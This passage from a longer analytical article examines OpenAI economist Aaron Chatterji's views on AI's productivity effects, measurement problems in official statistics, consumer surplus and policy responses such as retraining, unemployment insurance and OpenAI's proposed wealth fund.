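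There are several reasons to expect less. Workers estimated the savings themselves, and people are not very good at judging how long a task would have taken without a tool. The survey also doesn't cover what they did with the time they saved. Johnston and colleagues cite a field experiment by Dillon and colleagues (2025) in which an AI tool for email, meetings and writing saved workers time, but the experiment found little evidence that it changed the amount or kind of work they did.

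Some of the time AI saves one worker may also be lost by another. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 55% of the 299 people who answered said they had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated. Dealing with it took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. A saving of 40 to 60 minutes a day is about three to five hours a week, so losing 1.6 hours would cancel a good part of it.

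A company can save time on a task without producing more. If lawyers draft contracts twice as fast, but the one partner who must approve each contract is already fully booked, the firm will complete no more contracts until it changes how it approves them. This is why Chatterji puts reorganization before productivity in the chain.

Evidence from profits is also weak so far. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. This measure would miss any growth in the effect at companies that already reported one. But if heavier use were quickly raising profits, more companies would probably report some effect.

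Chatterji says productivity is a lagging indicator. He told iCapital that his team had been studying the railroad, the semiconductor and the internet, and that even these took a while to show up in the statistics. At Columbia Business School, he distinguished productivity from the boost that spending on AI infrastructure gives the economy. A new data center adds to GDP during construction, whether or not anyone later uses it well.

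The historical argument is a good reason not to dismiss AI over flat productivity figures, but it is not evidence that the gains will come, since a technology that never raised productivity would look the same in its early years. Testing the argument would require knowing how long a delay is too long, and Chatterji has avoided giving a date. He did tell iCapital in August that the returns to adoption would be "the story of the next quarter." That prediction is compatible with the historical argument, because returns at individual firms could well appear long before national productivity changes, but only the prediction can be checked soon.

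### Small businesses and scientific discovery

Chatterji expects some of the gains to come from small businesses that could never afford much expertise. He told iCapital that in many places AI is "the first expert" a business owner has been able to consult, though people often worry about it challenging experts. His team found that marketing was the most common use of AI among entrepreneurs. Someone who is good at making furniture but not at selling it may now be able to do both. He noted that the number of new businesses had risen sharply, but said a more careful study was needed to show whether AI was the cause. He also left open whether these businesses would hire as they grew or use AI to stay small.

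He puts more weight on science. When iCapital asked him for the most important economic question about AI, he said it was whether AI would drive growth, and that he would watch whether it speeds up innovation in semiconductors, life sciences and manufacturing. The reason is that research tools affect growth differently from office tools. If AI makes the whole economy 10% more productive and then stops improving, output rises once. If faster discovery instead raises annual productivity growth from 1.5% to 2%, the gain takes about 20 years to reach 10% but keeps growing after that.

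In 2025 Chatterji compared research to an endless corridor with doors on both sides. Scientists cannot open them all, but AI could let them look behind each one before deciding where to work. He expected drug companies to keep needing expert judgment and further experiments, and said that clinical trials, which date from an older way of testing drugs, might have to change too. Science therefore faces a delay like the one he sees in offices, because a model's better ideas do not become medicines until laboratories and regulators can keep up. His team's usage studies count messages and tokens, so they do not measure how much AI adds to growth through scientific discoveries.

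## What official statistics miss and what governments should do

Chatterji thinks that even if AI raises growth, official statistics will be slow to show it and will miss some of the benefit. The US Federal Reserve has announced five task forces on subjects central to monetary policy, including one that will try to improve economic data and another that will study how AI affects productivity and jobs. When iCapital asked Chatterji in August 2026 what he would work on if he advised the task forces, he said he would focus on measurement.

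### Surveys and task lists

Surveys usually ask firms whether they use AI. Chatterji thinks a yes or no matters less than depth of adoption, meaning how intensively an organization uses AI and for what. Suppose one dental clinic asks ChatGPT to write a birthday greeting once a month, while another has agents run its whole appointment book. Both would answer yes. If a quarter of clinics used AI this year and next, but those clinics all switched from greetings to agents in between, the survey would show no change.

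He would also like to know how firms think about the return on their investment. He admits that depth is very hard to measure. Token counts help measure intensity, but not how much work gets done.

Chatterji also criticizes O*NET, the database of tasks behind most research on AI exposure. He told iCapital that the tasks in O*NET don't necessarily match how people work now, and that even the researchers who rely on it think it could be better. "We as economists don't understand enough about work," he said. He would build a new system from the bottom up.

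For example, Richmond said on an April panel moderated by Chatterji (OpenAI, *Event Replay*, 2026) that when she hands a data analysis to Codex, she has to check the result before sending it to him. That checking is a new task, so it is unclear whether Codex has automated the analysis or only changed her part in it. Gregor Schubert, a finance professor at UCLA, said on the same panel that AI often works "middle to middle rather than end to end," with people setting up the work and checking it afterward. A fixed list of tasks would miss this new setup and checking work.

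This criticism also applies to research by Chatterji's own team. Richmond's framework for sorting occupations and the finding that many workers use ChatGPT for tasks historically associated with other jobs both start from lists of tasks. If the lists are out of date, some tasks that seem to belong to another occupation may be an ordinary but unrecorded part of the worker's own job.

### The value of free tools

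Consumer surplus is the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it. Suppose a parent spends two hours every weekend planning the family's meals and shopping, and a free chatbot cuts this to one. If the parent would have paid $15 for the extra hour, the chatbot has created $15 of consumer surplus. But GDP doesn't change, because it mostly counts what people buy and sell, and nobody bought anything. If the parent had instead paid a neighbor $15 to do half the work, the parent would have gained the same free hour, but GDP would have risen by $15.

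In January 2026 Chatterji told the Financial Times that he wanted "new ways to measure human value," including the value of domestic labor, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says AI Will Help Handle Household Chores*. His own example is planning his child's birthday party with AI.

In his foreword to OpenAI's *AI at Work* (2025), he cited an estimate by the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that this surplus is worth nearly $100 billion a year to consumers. That is a lot for a product most of them use for free, but only about a third of 1% of US GDP (roughly $30 trillion). Such estimates tend to be rough because economists usually have to ask people how much they would need to be paid to give up a free service.

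Chatterji overstates the point when he says that time he saves with ChatGPT "doesn't show up in GDP." GDP doesn't count time saved on a birthday party, but if a lawyer uses an hour saved at work to draft another contract for a client, GDP does include the fee. Consumer surplus can therefore explain why people feel a benefit that GDP misses, but not why businesses that use AI haven't reported much higher output or profits.

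The best evidence on how much of this activity takes place outside work comes from his own team. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied consumer accounts from the product's launch in November 2022 through July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Software sorted a representative sample of conversations by topic and by whether they concerned work. OpenAI said the sample contained 1.5 million conversations.

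Work-related messages grew steadily, but non-work messages grew faster and rose from 53% to more than 70% of the total. Most of this shift came from existing users, who used ChatGPT more for personal matters over time. Requests for practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of all conversations.

Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes later data from 100,000 conversations, which also show a steady move away from work use between July 2024 and December 2025. In April 2026 Richmond put the work-related share at about 30%, and OpenAI reported that the balance between work and non-work use in the first quarter of the year was in line with past trends.

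These figures don't show that people are using AI less at work. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which now runs through September 2026, excludes company accounts and Codex. If an accountant's employer buys ChatGPT Enterprise and the accountant moves all work questions there, the non-work share of messages on the personal account will rise even though the accountant uses AI for work as much as before. That share is also a poor measure of consumer surplus, because a user might save an hour of paperwork with one message and get a joke from the next.

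### Late productivity data and early construction spending

Chatterji expects AI's productivity gains, like those of earlier technologies, to reach national statistics late. Wharton professor Daniel Rock described one reason on the April panel, which he and two co-authors call the productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt a new technology must first invest in things that are hard to measure, such as new processes and a new culture, and meanwhile their productivity can seem to fall.

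For example, a clinic's staff might spend a tenth of their hours for six months redesigning appointments around an AI agent. They see fewer patients per hour worked, so measured productivity drops, although they may be building something valuable. If the new system works, productivity later rises above its old level. But during those six months, measured productivity would drop by the same amount if the redesign were a waste of time.

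Chatterji therefore wants earlier indicators. He told iCapital he was interested in a recent Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis report in which individual firms described productivity increases. He expects evidence to appear in reports like this before it reaches the national figures. These reports are a reasonable place to look, though firms with good news may be more willing to talk about it.

Spending on AI construction distorts GDP in the opposite direction by raising it before AI has made anyone more productive. Chatterji cited estimates that this spending has added between a quarter of a percent and 1% to GDP over the past two years, "depending on how you ask." In a $30 trillion economy, that is $75 billion to $300 billion.

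Imports probably explain part of this wide range. If a company spends $10 billion on a data center, including $6 billion on imported equipment, only $4 billion counts toward GDP, because statisticians subtract imports. An estimate that ignored this would be two and a half times the correct figure. Even the low end of Chatterji's range is close to the estimated consumer surplus from AI, so anyone who adds the value of free chatbots to GDP should also subtract the construction boom before crediting AI with higher productivity.

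### Who would supply better data

Chatterji would like all the AI labs to work with the government on a shared system for measuring AI use in near real time. This would fix a weakness in OpenAI's figures. If a bank switched from ChatGPT to Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's figures would show the bank's AI use falling even if its total use had risen.

The obvious objection to a voluntary system is that the labs would choose what to release. A lab could publish rapid growth in use and withhold evidence that its heaviest customers had stopped hiring. PYMNTS notes that critics have called research from Chatterji's own department selective, a complaint central to the dispute over its independence.

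Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) proposes a stricter approach, which would require AI labs and other firms, including Anthropic itself, to report how customers use AI and what happens to workers. OpenAI's public policy agenda, published the same month (OpenAI, 2026), supports "workforce transparency measures" but doesn't specify who would have to disclose what. Chatterji didn't tell iCapital whether he thought sharing should be compulsory. It probably should be, with the government setting the definitions, because otherwise the labs with the least flattering data would have the most reason not to take part.

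Even complete data on AI use would not show what happened to jobs. Researchers would have to link it to records of employment and pay, and Richmond said on the April panel that the United States lacks good administrative records of this kind by occupation. Researchers have to rely on smaller surveys.

The Federal Reserve will also have to manage conflicts of interest among its advisers. Its *Productivity and Jobs* lists the leaders of that task force as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic. They know the subject well, but each has ties to companies that gain from optimism about AI.

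### Retraining and schools

Chatterji thinks governments should act without waiting for better statistics. In his 2025 foreword, he wrote that a response to job losses among young professionals "begins with accelerating AI education and training efforts." He added that employers need incentives to offer training.

Chatterji wants employers to tell governments and schools which skills they are hiring for. Community colleges, which he considers very good at responding to this kind of information, could then design courses around those skills. For example, if several hospitals told a college they wanted billing staff who could check an AI agent's work, the college could teach that. Employers would keep training people after hiring them. In a September 2025 talk (OpenAI, *Event Replay*, 2025), he said he didn't want academics or a single AI lab to decide what the jobs of the future would need.

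The plan depends on employers knowing which skills they will need, and Chatterji concedes that these are hard to forecast. He said in the same talk that the meaning of AI fluency was changing every day, and that attempts to match training with jobs had often failed in other areas.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in this policy. On the day of the talk, it announced its own certificates and a jobs platform, both still in development, and Chatterji said the company would act as a "market maker" between workers and employers. OpenAI aims to help 10 million Americans improve their AI skills by 2030. A worker who learns on ChatGPT may well keep using it, so a public program should probably teach skills that work with any company's model.

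Randomized trials have found lasting earnings gains from some retraining programs that prepare people for jobs in a particular local industry, while broader programs have often done much less. This supports Chatterji's emphasis on employers, but it doesn't show that the successful programs would work for millions of people at once. Schubert said that five weeks of his course on AI was barely enough to make MBA students confident with the tools. He thought most workers would need 10 to 20 weeks, which is a long time to pay rent without wages.

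Chatterji puts the basics ahead of AI for children. He compares AI to a calculator, which his children could use for harder mathematics only after they had learned to add and multiply by hand. He would let older students use AI to prepare for class and look for weaknesses in their arguments, and then have them defend those arguments in person.

Chatterji still recommends science and computing, but he told iCapital that the push to teach every child to code had drawn attention away from the humanities. With AI, he said, the question is less "can I do it?" than "what should I do?", and people will also need to lead and delegate. This advice is sensible but will do little for recent graduates.

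### Automatic help and targeted help

Chatterji looks first to automatic stabilizers to help people who lose their jobs. These are government programs that pay out more in a downturn without a new decision by lawmakers. If a factory closes, its workers can claim unemployment insurance, and families whose income falls far enough can get food assistance. The benefits help recipients directly and support local shops, because recipients can keep spending. Chatterji worked in government after the financial crisis and the pandemic, and he told iCapital that people shouldn't overlook these tools or monetary policy.

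However, stabilizers work best when job losses resemble those in an ordinary recession. Richmond said the unemployment insurance system is well suited to someone who needs a few months to find similar work at another firm. AI may force people to move into very different occupations, so she suggested more generous or longer-lasting benefits. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* also favors repairing unemployment insurance, and notes that not everyone qualifies or can easily get it.

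Graduates who can't find a first job, the group Chatterji worries about most, are among the most likely to miss out. Unemployment insurance generally requires a record of recent earnings, so they usually get nothing. Stabilizers tied to the unemployment rate would also have done little about weak hiring, because that rate has stayed low.

Chatterji expects more difficulty if AI's effects fall mainly on particular industries or places. A city that depends on call centers, for example, could suffer badly while the national figures looked fine. He recommends retraining and targeted assistance in such cases.

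Targeted help has a poor reputation among some policy researchers because of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct federal program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*, from the policy institute Searchlight, argues that recent re-employment programs fell short because they were too narrow, and that OpenAI's proposal for temporary aid to workers in disrupted industries could repeat that mistake. Searchlight would rather expand programs for all unemployed workers, whether or not they can prove that AI took their jobs.

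Proving that AI caused a layoff would be harder than proving that trade did. Suppose an insurer starts using an AI system, loses a large client and then lets 50 clerks go. Neither the clerks nor the government could easily tell which event led to the layoffs. Requiring strict proof would leave many of the clerks without help, but if the government accepted weak proof, the program would cover nearly everybody who lost a job and differ little from a general one.

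This objection is stronger against OpenAI's proposal than against Chatterji's. He starts with general benefits and adds targeted help, and aid to a whole community doesn't require each worker to prove a cause. But if Congress passed only the targeted part, that part would have the weakness Searchlight describes.

### Chips, data centers and trained workers

Chatterji also supports government help for industries that private markets may not build on their own. He told iCapital that he first came to Washington believing mainly in entrepreneurs and deep capital markets. By his second period there, he said, both parties had come to think this approach was not enough for some technologies because they were so important to national security and so expensive to develop. He said the United States made none of the most advanced semiconductors before the CHIPS Act.

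The biggest challenge in building chip factories, in his account, was preparing workers for them. Few Americans knew what a job in a semiconductor plant involved, so someone had to explain it before people would invest in training. The training also had to be within commuting distance of where they lived. If a factory has funding and 2,000 jobs to fill, but the region has only 500 people who can do them, more money for the building won't open it any sooner.

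Chatterji judges the program a success because it has continued under a new administration and companies are building plants around the country. These are reasonable early signs, but they don't show whether the plants will be competitive or the subsidies were worth their cost. He is also assessing a program he coordinated.

Chatterji has made a similar case for investment in AI infrastructure, which OpenAI needs to grow. In its June agenda, OpenAI promises to pay its own way on energy and supports electricity rates that make data centers cover the extra costs they create. It also backs incentives for using registered apprentices in construction, which fits his lesson about workers.

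### Where OpenAI goes further

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a paper with much more ambitious ideas than Chatterji's. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, it proposes a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI doesn't say where the money for the fund would come from. The paper also proposes higher taxes on capital gains at the top, taxes on lasting AI profits and trials of a four-day week at full pay. OpenAI calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory."

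Chatterji has praised the paper only in general terms. On the April panel he said it contained "some good ideas," just after Richmond talked about building on existing programs. In August he told iCapital that it supported a wider conversation about sharing AI's benefits and helping workers. He didn't single out the fund, the taxes or the shorter week on either occasion.

| Idea | Chatterji | OpenAI's April paper | OpenAI's June agenda |
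|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Endorses it, with employers defining the skills | Training vouchers during major disruptions | Workforce training and regional AI hubs |
| Safety net | Endorses existing stabilizers, plus targeted help | Temporary aid that starts and stops automatically | "Adaptive safety nets," for further development |
| Public wealth fund | General praise for the paper only | Proposes it | For further development |
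| Tax changes | General praise for the paper only | Higher taxes on capital gains and AI profits | "Tax modernization," for further development |
| Four-day week | General praise for the paper only | Proposes trials | Not mentioned |

The June agenda is more cautious than the April paper. It presents training as something OpenAI supports now, but says only that a "more ambitious" program "contemplates" wealth funds and tax changes, and that program is still to be worked out with policymakers.

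OpenAI's proposed automatic aid would also depend on the statistics that Chatterji criticizes. Payments would begin when warning indicators crossed a set threshold and end when conditions improved. If the indicator were the unemployment rate, a long slump in hiring for young workers might never trigger payments.

Chatterji told iCapital that whether the gains from AI reach everyone is the "number one question for policy" and one of two things that keep him up at night. The measures he clearly supports mostly help people who have lost work or need new skills. They would help much less if nearly everyone kept a job but most of the new income went to the owners of AI companies. His policy views are least specific on that problem, which a wealth fund or higher taxes on capital would address more directly.
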